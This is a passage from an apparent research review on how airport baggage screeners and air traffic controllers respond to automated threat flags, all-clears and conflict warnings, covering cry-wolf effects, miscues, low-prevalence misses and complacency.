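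The machine helped screeners detect more bombs in trays, but they still dismissed 42 percent of its correct flags on trays and 54 percent of those on packed bags. They also did badly on the bombs it missed. The machine alone would have found 75 percent of the bombs, but screeners using it found roughly half of those in trays and about 40 percent of those in bags.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that the machine helped when the task was easier. This seems to conflict with the experiment on 122 screeners, in which a good machine helped most with bare explosives, the hardest of the explosive threats. Both results make sense if a flag helps only with threats that screeners would often miss on their own but can confirm by looking. Screeners already find most complete bombs in ordinary bags, and a bomb in a packed laptop may be impossible to confirm. But the 2022 study lacked a fourth group, with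 packed bags and no machine. Without the machine, screeners might have found even fewer of the bombs in packed bags, so it may have helped there too.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the dismissed flags to a moderate cry-wolf effect, but their study leaves the cause in doubt. The trays and the packed bags had exactly the same number of false alarms, so false alarms alone cannot explain why screeners dismissed more correct flags on the packed bags. The study also had no group whose machine gave fewer false alarms. Screeners may clear a flagged bag because they no longer believe the frames, or because they study the frame and see only a laptop, and the researchers cannot distinguish these reasons with this design.

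Screeners accepted 13 percent of wrong flags on trays and 8 percent on packed bags, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the rates for correct and wrong flags give a d' of about 1.3 in both groups, assuming equally wide bell curves. This would mean that packing the devices into bags made screeners less willing to call a flagged image suspicious, but not much worse at telling correct flags from wrong ones. The team likewise found that screeners were more willing overall to call trays suspicious than bags.

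Screeners' scores on a twelve-item questionnaire about their trust in the machine did not correlate significantly with how often they accepted its flags. An airport that surveyed its screeners about trust would therefore learn little about how many correct flags they dismiss.

### A frame in the wrong place

A false alarm on a harmless bag leads to a search at most. A miscue, in which the machine frames the wrong part of an image that contains a threat, may be more serious because it draws attention away from the threat. In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan asked students to find knives in greyscale X-ray images while a machine pointed to the suspected spot. The pointing helped, especially when the machine was reliable, but when it pointed to the wrong place, students missed most of the knives.

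Huegli and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also happens to professionals, and whether a frame meant for explosives can distract from a different kind of weapon. They recruited 112 screeners at one international airport and excluded six with incomplete data and seven with unusually low detection rates, which left 99. Each screener judged 534 colour images, each showing a bag from two directions. Of these, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, and no image contained more than one threat.

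Every group worked with a machine that framed 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 wrong flags. The groups differed only in where the wrong flags appeared:

- In the false alarm group, all 32 were on harmless bags.
- In the miscue group, 16 were on bags with a gun and 16 on bags with a knife, always in the wrong spot.
- In the mixed group, 16 were on harmless bags, 8 on bags with a gun and 8 on bags with a knife.

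The screeners knew the machine could make all these errors, but not how often it made each kind. They first practised on 66 images and learned after each one whether they had been right. During the test they received no feedback.

Both groups that received miscues found fewer knives than the false alarm group, by about 8 percentage points. Guns are larger and vary less in shape, and miscues affected their detection less. The mixed group found fewer guns than the false alarm group, but the miscue group did not differ reliably from it. Response times were similar across the groups, so the screeners who missed more knives had not simply rushed.

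The eight-point drop in detection may understate the harm a single miscue does, because it is an average over all 32 knives, and only half of them had a misplaced frame in the miscue group. If the whole drop occurred on those images, detection on them was about 16 points lower. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knives had a misplaced frame, so a drop of the same size would mean detection was about 32 points lower on the affected images. Alternatively, the miscues may have made screeners search less well in general. The group averages are consistent with both explanations.

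The loss might also be smaller at an airport, because the team counted a hit only if the screener clicked on the actual threat. A screener who accepted a frame wrongly placed around a jar and rejected the bag was scored as having missed the knife, but a colleague might well find it when opening the bag. If the colleague only tested the jar for traces of explosive, the knife would still get through.

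Bomb detection hardly differed between groups, at 93 percent with false alarms, 92 percent with miscues and 90 percent with both. The screeners must have been looking for bombs themselves, because the machine had flagged only 48 of the 64. Even if they accepted all 48 correct flags, they must have found at least 60 percent of the other 16 bombs to reach 90 percent overall, and at least 72 percent to reach 93 percent. Even if they found every unflagged bomb, they must have accepted at least 87 percent of the correct flags to reach 90 percent overall, far above the 46 to 58 percent for bombs inside electronics.

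Two differences could explain the gap. The bombs were easier to recognise, and more of the machine's flags were correct (48 of 80, or 60 percent, compared with 26 percent in the electronics study). Both changed at once, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. Within the experiment on 122 screeners, however, people were more likely to accept the same machine's flags on complete bombs than on bare explosives, so what screeners can see in the image matters even when the machine's record stays the same.

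Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners were not complacent, meaning that they did not accept the machine's output without checking. Screeners accepted correct flags far more often than wrong ones, and those in the miscue group were less likely than the other two groups to accept a wrong one. In the miscue group, every wrong flag meant that a gun or knife was somewhere else in the bag, and the team thinks the screeners learned to keep searching. In the mixed group, a wrong flag could mean a weapon elsewhere or no weapon at all, which made the habit harder to learn. The team adds that nobody could become complacent about a machine when only 48 of its 80 flags are correct. Trust scores averaged about 3 out of 7 in every group.

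This is good evidence that screeners did not accept frames blindly. It does not rule out complacency in general, which is more likely when a machine is almost always right. The experiment could not test for that with 32 wrong flags out of 80. A frame can also do harm even if the screener does not trust it. Screeners may have missed the knives because they checked the frame, correctly decided that it was wrong, and then stopped looking. The team suggests future work with eye tracking, which could show whether this happened.

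The study's main limitations are that it took place at a single airport and that 24 percent of the bags contained a threat, far more than at a checkpoint. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm in real work, where threats are rarer, which is plausible but untested. They also describe many of their effects as small. The loss may have been smaller than in Goh's experiment partly because the images were in colour, which makes prohibited items easier to find.

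### Where students and professionals differ

Much of what psychologists know about machine advice comes from experiments on students. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared students with professional screeners. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had a simulated aid, which they could switch at any time between no help, a frame around the whole bag and a frame around the suspected object. The aid always raised an alarm when a weapon was present, but it also raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object. About 75 percent of its alarms were right.

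The aid raised the students' d' from 1.15 to 1.49, but the screeners scored about 2.3 with or without it. With the aid, students clicked on the weapon in 57 percent of the images that contained one, up from 42 percent. The screeners' rise from 74 to 78 percent could have been due to chance. The study was small, with 15 people in each group after one student was excluded. It also used only guns and knives, which screeners find relatively easy to spot. An experiment with bare explosives might have shown a benefit for screeners too, as the study of 122 did.

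Screeners accepted 76 percent of the aid's alarms and students 58 percent, although Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected students to be more compliant. These figures come from 15 students and only 12 screeners, because three screeners had turned the aid off. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. The researchers suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already seen, while students used it to decide.

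A simpler possible explanation for the screeners' higher compliance figure is that they find more weapons on their own. The average scores imply that, without any aid, screeners rejected roughly three quarters of the bags with a weapon and students about half. Someone who finds most of the weapons anyway will agree with most correct alarms, and the usual measure counts that agreement as compliance. The higher figure therefore does not mean that screeners deferred more to the machine.

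People's responses also depend on which object the machine marks. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 120 psychology students search 256 greyscale images for guns and knives. For half of the students, the machine's false alarms marked objects shaped rather like a weapon, such as part of a luggage roller that could pass for a gun. For the other half, they marked objects that looked nothing like a weapon, such as a plastic box. The machine was right 91 percent of the time for some students and 72 percent for others.

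Students accepted 79 percent of all flags when the false flags were plausible and 70 percent when they were implausible. Their d' was also lower with plausible false flags, at 2.14 compared with 2.57. The paper's abstract reports lower compliance when false flags were plausible, but the results and discussion both report higher compliance. The average scores also suggest higher compliance, since they imply that students wrongly rejected about 20 percent of harmless bags when the false flags were plausible and about 7 percent when they were not.

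An obviously silly flag is therefore easy to dismiss, but such flags did not lower trust ratings for the machine. The researchers point out that a better detector makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may look more like real threats and be harder for a person to correct. This problem applies most directly to software that looks for guns and knives, since wrong flags for explosives are often hard to dismiss anyway.

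Half of the students also read that the machine might fail because it could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. This explanation did not improve their detection, and it made them slower to report real weapons, at 1.59 seconds instead of 1.37. A longer training session with examples and feedback might work better, but this result gives little reason to expect much from a paragraph of instructions. Students also underestimated the better machine's reliability by about 20 percentage points and the worse one's by about 10.

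The wording of the machine's alarm may matter too. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students look for guns, knives, scissors and cutters in a simulation of screening at an underground railway. The students knew how reliable the machine was. With a plain alarm, their sensitivity (d') was higher than the machine's at every level of reliability, by about 70 percent when the machine was 70 percent reliable and 11 percent when it was 90 percent reliable. Adding two less certain messages lowered the students' d' to 1.87 with the most reliable machine, which had a d' of 2.56 by itself.

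Extra information about the machine's confidence should help in theory, so the drop is interesting, but only six students worked at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the machine, assuming he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Many people in larger experiments were also less accurate than the machine, so excluding him may have made the teamwork look better than it was.

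The student experiments seem most useful for showing what can go wrong, such as a misplaced frame or a convincing false alarm, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on screeners. Students get more help from a machine that finds guns and knives because they have more to learn from it, and miscues hurt Goh's students more than the professionals. Screeners lose part of their advantage over students when the threat has no familiar shape.

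### The price of searching every flagged bag

In 2020, Hügli and colleagues recommended that when a machine's flags are mostly wrong, screeners should be clearly instructed to send every flagged bag to a physical search. The 2022 and 2025 papers recommend the same without that condition. Screeners would still inspect every image for weapons and for bombs the machine had not framed.

The electronics study allows a rough estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. The table combines the study's reported rates, on the assumption that a physical search always finds the bomb.

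| Where the devices are, and who decides | Bombs found | Harmless bags searched, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In trays, screener decides | about 54% | about 94 |
| In trays, every flagged image searched | about 85% | about 182 |
| In bags, screener decides | about 39% | about 35 |
| In bags, every flagged image searched | about 80% | about 128 |

For devices in packed bags, the new rule would double the share of bombs found and more than triple the number of searches. If one bag in a million contained such a bomb, staff would carry out about 230,000 additional searches for each additional bomb they found. This may still be worthwhile, given the harm a bomb on an aircraft can do and because the risk of a search may deter people from trying to bring one aboard. But that many additional searches would be more than a minor change in procedure.

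Citing computer simulations, CASRA says that a checkpoint's existing staff could search about 5 percent of bags because of machine flags, but that searching 20 percent is impractical. The machine in the electronics study flagged about 10 percent of harmless images, twice the level that existing staff could handle. For the sensitive machine in the experiment on 122 screeners, the recommendation would mean 200 needless searches per 1,000 harmless bags.

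One solution is to choose a machine that flags fewer bags. The second machine in that experiment flagged only 60 percent of explosives and 5 percent of other bags. If staff searched every bag it flagged, they would find at least 60 percent of bare explosives, with an amount of searching that CASRA considers manageable. Screeners who could overrule the more sensitive machine found at most about 57 percent. A checkpoint could therefore catch more bare explosives with the less sensitive setting, provided that nobody dismissed its flags. It would still miss many of the explosives that the machine didn't flag, unless screeners recognised them unaided, which they find difficult.

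Newer scanners may make this compromise unnecessary. According to airports and manufacturers, explosives detection on CT scanners could soon have a false alarm rate below 5 percent. The 2025 paper assumes that such systems will also detect at least 80 percent of explosives, and concludes that existing staff could reasonably search every flagged bag, even with software for detecting guns and knives added. The part about adding this software looks optimistic, because two independent systems that each flagged 5 percent of harmless bags would together flag nearly 10 percent.

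Miscues need a different remedy. A screener who must reject every flagged bag has little reason to finish examining the image, so finding a knife at the other end of the bag depends on the person who opens it. In CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34*, a summary of the 2025 study for practitioners, Hügli and Schwaninger advise screeners to inspect the whole image whenever there is a flag, but do not repeat the study's advice to search every flagged bag. Inspecting the whole image takes only a few seconds, but it would not stop screeners from dismissing correct flags.

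No experiment with these screeners has included either instruction or the physical search. The figures for searching every flagged bag are therefore based on the assumption that staff search each one with equal care, however many harmless ones they have already opened.

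## Experiments with screeners: when the machine flags nothing or says safe

Explosives detection systems leave 80 to 94 percent of harmless bags unflagged, so most of a screener's decisions come after no alarm. Searching those bags less carefully saves time on nearly all of them, but some of the threats the machine missed will get through. Fewer studies examine how screeners respond to unflagged bags than to flagged ones, and a larger share of them use students as participants. As in the experiments on flags, the researchers simulated the machines and chose their errors.

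### Three kinds of all-clear

What a screener should infer when a machine flags nothing depends on which threats it can detect. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 bags contain a bomb and another 10 contain a knife, and that the machine flags 75 percent of bags with a threat it can detect and 7 percent of all other bags. If it detects only explosives, the chance of a bomb in an unflagged bag falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 370, but the chance of a knife stays at about 1 in 100. The screener could reasonably look less hard for bombs but should look just as hard for knives. That may be difficult, because screeners search for both in the same look at the image.

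If the machine also detects knives, the chance of either threat falls to about 1 in 370, and a shorter search overall makes sense. But "all threats" still means only the kinds that the software can detect, and any other banned object is as likely to be present as before.

An explicit "no threat" gives screeners no more information than silence if they already know that the machine has examined the bag. Otherwise it can give them much more. In one condition of the experiment by Hügli and colleagues, for example, the sensitive machine was on for only a quarter of bags. An explicit all-clear from this machine would divide the odds of an explosive by about 5.7, whereas silence would divide them by only 1.2 if the screener could not tell whether the machine was on. The wording also matters, because "no explosives found" describes a test result, while "safe" appears to cover the whole bag.

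### How people search when threats are rare

Even without a machine's advice, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Wolfe's group later repeated the experiment with X-ray images of baggage. Volunteers missed 20 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46 percent when 2 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

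Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that American officers who had just been trained still missed rare targets. The officers inspected five sets of bags, according to Hopkin in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers detected them better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

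People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. When targets are rare, "no" is nearly always the right answer, and volunteers gave it much faster. Another explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target. In the baggage experiment, false alarms fell as misses rose, which a higher threshold would produce. Haste alone should have lowered d', a measure of how well the volunteers could tell targets from non-targets, but d' did not fall.

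Wolfe and Van Wert tested the explanation that people hurry the answer they give most often by making targets very common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces their summary. When 98 percent of bags contained a weapon instead of 50 percent, false alarms rose from 18 to 58 percent and misses fell from 15 to 2 percent. If the explanation were right, "yes" answers should have become faster, but they didn't. The experiment had only 12 usable participants, but the change in error rates was very large.

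People also search less when targets are rare. Donnelly and colleagues describe eye-movement studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. The two explanations are compatible, because a searcher decides both whether each object is a target and when to stop looking. The d' result is weaker evidence than it seems that people don't stop early. Because prohibited items vary more than harmless bags, a higher threshold tends to raise d' by itself, which could hide a loss from searching less.

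*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only a burst of images with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Threat image projection also relies on frequent targets and feedback.

Raising the overall number of targets may not be enough, because detection also depends on how common each kind of object is. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The game had 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the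 time, but only 27 percent of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rare items, so not expecting to see them may not explain the whole difference.

A machine's all-clear should make the problem worse. The machine flags most of the threats, so few remain in the unflagged bags, and those few may be unusual ones that the screener has hardly ever seen.

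### Experiments with an explicit "no threat"

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of an image people search when an automated aid has already judged it. They tested 45 novices on greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. For half of the session, the aid showed a red or green signal before each image and then the words "threat item" or "no threat" beside it. The aid judged the whole image and did not mark a location. Participants saw the image for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it bit by bit by moving a small window with the mouse.

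In every 60 images, the aid missed one of the 30 weapons and made eight false alarms. Only 1 in 23 of the images it labelled "no threat" contained a weapon.

With the aid, participants stopped searching harmless images earlier and uncovered slightly less of each, probably by a few percentage points. Overall accuracy was also slightly lower, at 86.3 percent rather than 88.3 percent, but the shorter search does not seem to be the reason. Judging by the averages, participants found about 90 percent of the weapons with or without the aid, while their false alarms rose from about 13 to 17 percent with it. They would have found 97 percent of the weapons by accepting every red signal, so they must have overruled several correct ones.

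The experiment provides less evidence about wrong all-clears because each participant saw only two, both near the end of a block of images. The measure of search also combines all harmless images, including those on which the aid gave a false alarm.

Time pressure hurt detection far more than the aid did. Participants who had 10 seconds per image found 94 percent of the weapons, and those who had 5 seconds found 84 percent. The 5-second group also found fewer weapons outside the quarter of the image where most weapons appeared, which suggests that they checked the most likely place first and ran out of time. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people under time pressure relied more on the aid, although some earlier studies with tighter time limits had.

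In Zhou's 2026 study of underground railway screening, the aid also judged every image, labelling it "Danger" or "Safe" and drawing a red rectangle around anything it detected. The 18 students had 9 seconds per image, and 30 percent of the images contained a forbidden item. The table gives the aid's intended error rates.

| Aid's reliability | Forbidden items labelled "Safe" | Harmless images labelled "Danger" | "Safe" labels that were wrong | "Danger" labels that were wrong |
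|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 16% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 37% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 21% |

Each student worked at one level of reliability, with 100 images for each of three displays. One showed the plain labels. Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases. The last hid the images labelled "Safe", so the student judged only the others. Zhou calls this display "automated decision", but it corresponds to what airports call image on alarm only.

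The study measured sensitivity, response times and trust. It does not report how often students followed a wrong "Safe" or a wrong "Danger", and readers cannot work this out from the sensitivity scores. With plain labels and the most reliable aid, students reached a d' of about 2.8. They could have reached that score by checking every image, or by clearing every "Safe" image without looking while accepting all the correct "Danger" labels and dismissing about four in ten of the wrong ones. The students never worked without an aid, so the study cannot show whether "Safe" made them search less than usual.

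In interviews, students with the 70 percent aid said they felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully and thought hiding those images was unacceptable. Students with the 90 percent aid were willing to follow its advice. They gave the display that hid "Safe" images the highest trust ratings, though most differences between displays were not statistically reliable.

The "Possible safe" label should have helped students decide where to look harder. With the 90 percent aid, about 2 in 9 of the images with that label contained a forbidden item, compared with 1 in 57 of those labelled "Safe". But with the extra labels, the sensitivity of students using this aid fell below the machine's. They may not have worked out what the labels implied, or may have found four messages confusing.

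These results only partly apply to airports. The "safe" label covered every item the students were looking for, but the same label from software that detects only guns and knives would not cover bombs. The students were not screeners, and they saw forbidden items far more often than screeners do. Screeners would plausibly also be more willing to skip "safe" images from a machine they knew to be reliable, but Zhou's evidence for this comes from a few interviews.

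### Machines whose only errors are misses

The experiment by Onnasch and colleagues shows more closely what happens when an alarm stays silent, because its alarms never went off falsely. The 65 students watched four engine gauges while keeping a cursor on target with a joystick and managing fuel levels. The gauges failed 16 times in each of three ten-minute blocks. Students with an alarm knew that it was imperfect but not how often it missed a failure.

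The last column of the table is calculated from the reported detection rates, assuming that students responded to every alarm. If they ignored some, they must have found more of the failures that raised no alarm than the column shows.

| Failures the alarm caught | Failures that student and alarm caught together | Failures missed by the alarm that students found |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | (73% of all failures) |
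| 69% | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 92% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93% | 46% |
| 94% | 96% | 33% |

When one of the two weaker alarms missed a failure, students found it almost as often as students without an alarm found failures overall. Students with the better alarms found a much smaller share of the failures their alarm missed. The lowest figure is uncertain because the best alarm missed only three failures per student, or 39 across the group of 13. The combined results of student and alarm did not differ reliably between the groups with alarms, so it is safer to say that better alarms did no harm overall than that they helped.

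Eye tracking supports the idea that students adapted to their alarm. Those with the two best alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges throughout. Those with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more, and this difference grew from block to block, entirely in periods without an alarm. Students also rated the two best alarms as less reliable than they were, so overestimating the alarms does not explain why they checked the gauges less.

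### Complacency or a sensible saving

Many researchers interpret such results as complacency, a form of over-reliance. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored aircraft displays with automated support that was 87, 98 or 99.7 percent reliable. People noticed fewer of the support's misses when it was more reliable, and three long sessions of experience did not correct this. Wickens and Dixon, however, combined 22 studies and found that the person and machine together did better as the machine improved. Below about 70 percent reliability, people did worse with the machine than without it.

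Both findings can be true, since a good machine leaves few misses to notice. But a complacent person and a sensible one would both be likely to find a smaller share of those misses. Telling the two people apart requires some idea of how much checking is worthwhile.

Suppose that every additional second of search costs the same and finds the same fraction of the threats still undiscovered. The best moment to stop is when another second would cost more than it is expected to gain. At that moment:

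share of threats left unfound = k ÷ chance of a threat

The constant k depends on how much a second is worth, how much harm a miss does and how fast the person searches. If an all-clear makes a threat four times less likely, the best search misses four times as large a share of the remaining threats. If that share comes out above 100 percent, searching is not worthwhile.

By this standard, the students in the gauge experiment were not complacent. The best alarm left them one-sixteenth of the failures to find, but the share they missed rose only about two and a half times, from 27 to 67 percent. The novices in the luggage experiment also seem to have been cautious. An image labelled "no threat" was less than one-tenth as likely as the average image to contain a weapon, yet the aid reduced their search only slightly.

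In the gauge experiment, however, students with good alarms spent more time looking at the tracking task, but by the last block they were no better at it than the others. If the extra attention didn't help them, they could have kept watching the gauges without losing anything. Screeners do gain something by finishing an image early, because it shortens the queue.

There are stronger reasons for caution at a checkpoint. The calculation treats the chance of a threat as fixed, but an attacker who knows what the machine misses can choose to bring that, which would make an unflagged bag more likely to contain a threat than the machine's error rates suggest. Screeners also seldom learn of a miss, whereas the students with the worst alarm noticed many of its misses and responded by looking more.

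Professional screeners found most of the unflagged bombs in the 2025 experiment on miscues, but the machine's frequent errors gave them good reason to keep looking. A better test of complacency would use a threat the machine cannot detect. If screeners find fewer knives when an explosives detection system flags nothing than when they have no machine, they are searching less without justification. Rieger, Zhou and Onnasch could not test this, because in their experiments the aid covered everything participants had to find.

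### CASRA's eye-tracking experiment

CASRA announced in June 2025 that it had carried out an experiment on detecting prohibited items in cabin baggage. CASRA wanted to find out how much the software improves detection when it correctly marks a threat, whether a miss by the software does harm, and whether screeners focus less when they use it. It recorded screeners' eye movements to learn, among other things, how long they looked at a threat with and without the software.

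Donnelly and colleagues distinguish targets that searchers never look at from targets they look at but fail to recognise. A screener's answers don't show which kind of miss occurred, but eye movements can. If screeners never look at the guns that the software missed, they are probably ending the search too early. If they look at the guns and still clear the bag, the lack of a flag may have raised their threshold for reporting a threat, and telling them to search for longer might not help.

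A shorter average search would not by itself show harm, since a screener who sees a correctly framed gun can stop at once. The most useful comparison would use images where the software has missed a weapon. Images with a bomb would also be useful, because software that detects guns and knives gives screeners no reason to search less for explosives.

CASRA said it would share the results after analysing the data. Its *News & Newsletter* (2026), which has entries up to June 2026, does not announce any results.

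## Experiments with controllers: conflict warnings and suggested solutions

Like a screener with an unflagged bag, a controller whose display shows no warning must decide how hard to keep looking for problems themselves. But air traffic keeps moving, and two aircraft that are safely apart now may be in conflict after the controller's next instruction. Software can also do more for a controller than for a screener, because it can suggest how to resolve the conflicts it finds.

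The warnings in these experiments came mostly from rule-based software that predicts each aircraft's path and checks the distance between aircraft. Some of the suggested solutions came from people. Researchers recorded how they solved a conflict and later presented those solutions as the computer's. All the experiments took place in simulators, usually with few controllers.

### When the aid misses a conflict

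*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) describes experiments with experienced controllers in simulated "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions that controllers now make. Controllers would need software to help them find conflicts. In one experiment, a reliable aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In another, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

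An imperfect aid may still make traffic safer overall. A comparison on a conflict that the aid got wrong measures the harm from its errors but not the benefit from the conflicts it gets right. Suppose an aid points out 95 percent of conflicts and the controller acts on every warning. If the controller would have found 90 percent alone, the aid helps even if the controller finds none of the conflicts it misses. If the controller would have found 99 percent alone, the aid helps only if the controller still finds more than four in five of those. An aid can therefore do more harm to people who are already very good at the job, as controllers probably are at detecting conflicts.

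Controllers may miss more conflicts with an aid even if they don't trust it blindly. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied cases in which aircraft came too close over Sweden although the detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the possible conflicts the tool flags may leave controllers less time to search for others. In an FAA simulation, more automation drew the assisting controller's attention from the radar display to the tool, while heavier traffic drew it back. Telling controllers to check every warning carefully could therefore make them miss more of the conflicts the tool doesn't flag.

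Searching for conflicts may also help a controller solve them. A controller who has just compared all the aircraft in a sector knows which altitudes are free and which turns would cause trouble, but may have to work this out first if software detected the conflict. Mercer, Homola and colleagues designed a NASA simulation to examine this. One controller worked one sector and was responsible for resolving conflicts, in some conditions without having helped detect them. The researchers also varied the amount of traffic and the length of each run, because a controller with little to do may take a while to lose track of the traffic.

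Experiments with eight or twelve controllers can't show much about how often controllers overlook conflicts that an aid misses. A controller who has just been misled by an aid will probably watch it more closely, so each person provides only about one fair observation. Even if every controller in the experiment notices the conflict that the aid missed, the true share who would overlook it could be as high as 31 percent with eight controllers, or 22 percent with twelve, at the 95 percent confidence level.

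Small groups are more useful for comparing the same people's work with and without an aid, but even then the effect has to appear in nearly everyone. If seven of eight controllers do better with the aid and one does worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time.

### Conflict warnings on the radar display

A conflict probe is software that predicts conflicts further ahead than a conflict alert does. In American en route centres, the radar controller talks to the pilots and sometimes has an assistant with a separate display. The conflict probe's warnings appeared only on the assistant's display, where a radar controller working alone could easily overlook them. The FAA was considering showing the warnings on the radar display too, and wanted to know how reliable they would have to be.

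In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2016), Willems, Masalonis and colleagues tested eight certified controllers. Each worked alone at both displays for twelve 50-minute runs. The simulated airspace, above 24,000 feet, was based on a sector near Indianapolis with one of the highest rates of predicted conflicts in the country. Traffic rose to about 24 aircraft at a time, 25 percent above the level at which the FAA's monitoring system would flag the sector as busy. The conflict probe predicted conflicts between aircraft up to ten minutes ahead. It gave a red warning if the predicted paths came closer than the required five nautical miles, and a yellow warning if only the margins of uncertainty around the paths came that close. Most false warnings were yellow.

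The researchers planned to compare five levels of reliability, from 60 to 86 percent, but the simulator failed to pass these settings to the warning software, which used its default settings in every run. They discovered the mistake only while analysing the data, when the results didn't fit the intended settings. The experiment therefore cannot show how reliable the warnings need to be. Because the default settings should have produced warnings less reliable than those already in use, Willems and colleagues conclude that controllers will accept such warnings. That is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that eight people tolerated one low level of reliability.

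The percentages are also hard to interpret because the team's definition of reliability counted every harmless pair of aircraft that the software did not flag as a success. The overall accuracy figure for baggage scanners treats unflagged harmless bags the same way. In an earlier analysis, FAA researchers estimated from published experiments that automation must be right about 65 percent of the time to improve performance, though with a wide margin of error. The conflict probe reached that threshold only if harmless pairs counted as successes.

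#### Quicker corrections

The position of the warnings did vary as planned, and the clearest benefit was that controllers corrected their own instructions faster. On 22 occasions, a controller told a pilot to climb or descend and then withdrew all or part of the instruction because of another aircraft. The correction took 26 seconds on average when a warning appeared on the radar display and 63 seconds when none did. Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each would close about ten nautical miles in the 37 seconds saved, twice the required separation.

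This comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. The 22 occasions came from only eight controllers, so they were not independent. Three of the twelve slower cases came from runs in which the radar display could show warnings but had not shown one for that aircraft. Those conflicts may have been less urgent, and a slower correction may have been sensible. The comparison also leaves out any poor instruction that a controller never corrected.

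In another 22 cases, a controller told a pilot to hurry a climb or descent. An experienced controller on the research team judged that the instruction was early planning, rather than a late reaction, in 5 of the 7 cases with a warning on the radar display and in 5 of the 15 without one. None of the 7 came after a conflict alert, while 4 of the 15 did. Both differences could be due to chance.

Controllers also used the warnings to test their own plans. Twelve times, a controller typed in a new altitude, saw a warning appear, and changed the plan before giving the pilot that altitude. The second entry came six seconds after the first on average, and none of these cases led to a conflict alert. One controller wanted to move an aircraft from 33,000 to 34,000 feet to avoid another, but saw that this would create a new conflict and turned the aircraft ten degrees to the right instead. Advice seems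 especially useful at this stage, when the controller has already thought about the problem but can still easily change the plan.

#### What silence means when traffic is moving

One controller turned an aircraft to avoid a restricted area and put it in the path of another aircraft. The conflict probe had not warned about the pair before the turn. After the conflict alert went off, the controller remarked that there had been no earlier warning and said, "I completely forgot about it." One case can't show how common such lapses are, but it illustrates a difference from baggage screening. A bag's contents stay the same after the machine examines it, whereas the absence of a conflict warning applies only to the aircraft's expected paths and may be out of date after the controller's next instruction.

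Controllers also doubted the software when it was right not to show a conflict. One looked at two aircraft that would pass about six nautical miles apart and asked, "How are you two not red?" The software was applying its five-mile rule and had put a yellow warning on the assistant's display, but the controller was using only the radar display and thought the software had missed a conflict. Willems and colleagues explain that a gap of 5.5 miles may be comfortable on a clear day but not in turbulence or cloud, when an aircraft may not keep to its expected path. In the debriefing, several controllers asked for warnings about near-conflicts, but their preferred limits ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles.

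Controllers reported nuisance warnings only in runs that combined the older prediction method with extra yellow warnings on the radar display. One complained that the extra warnings made the tool "totally useless". The older method and the extra warnings were always used together, so the experiment can't show whether better prediction reduced the nuisance or controllers preferred fewer warnings.

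A programming error provided some evidence about false alarms. It caused some warnings to appear in ordinary red instead of a muted colour, although the aircraft were clearly at different altitudes. The controllers learned to ignore these warnings, and the researchers saw little or no sign that anyone acted on them. The controllers' trust ratings did not seem unusually low either. This was milder than the screeners' cry-wolf effect, perhaps because two altitudes are much easier to check than a framed object in a bag.

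Conflict alerts involve a similar trade-off between early warnings and nuisance alerts. If the software looks less far ahead, it gives fewer alerts about aircraft that would have stayed apart anyway, but controllers have less time to deal with real conflicts. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation of a shorter warning time for controllers who handle traffic around airports. Reducing nuisance alerts had long been a priority, but nobody had collected hard data on which to base a change in timing.

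#### The cost to other tasks

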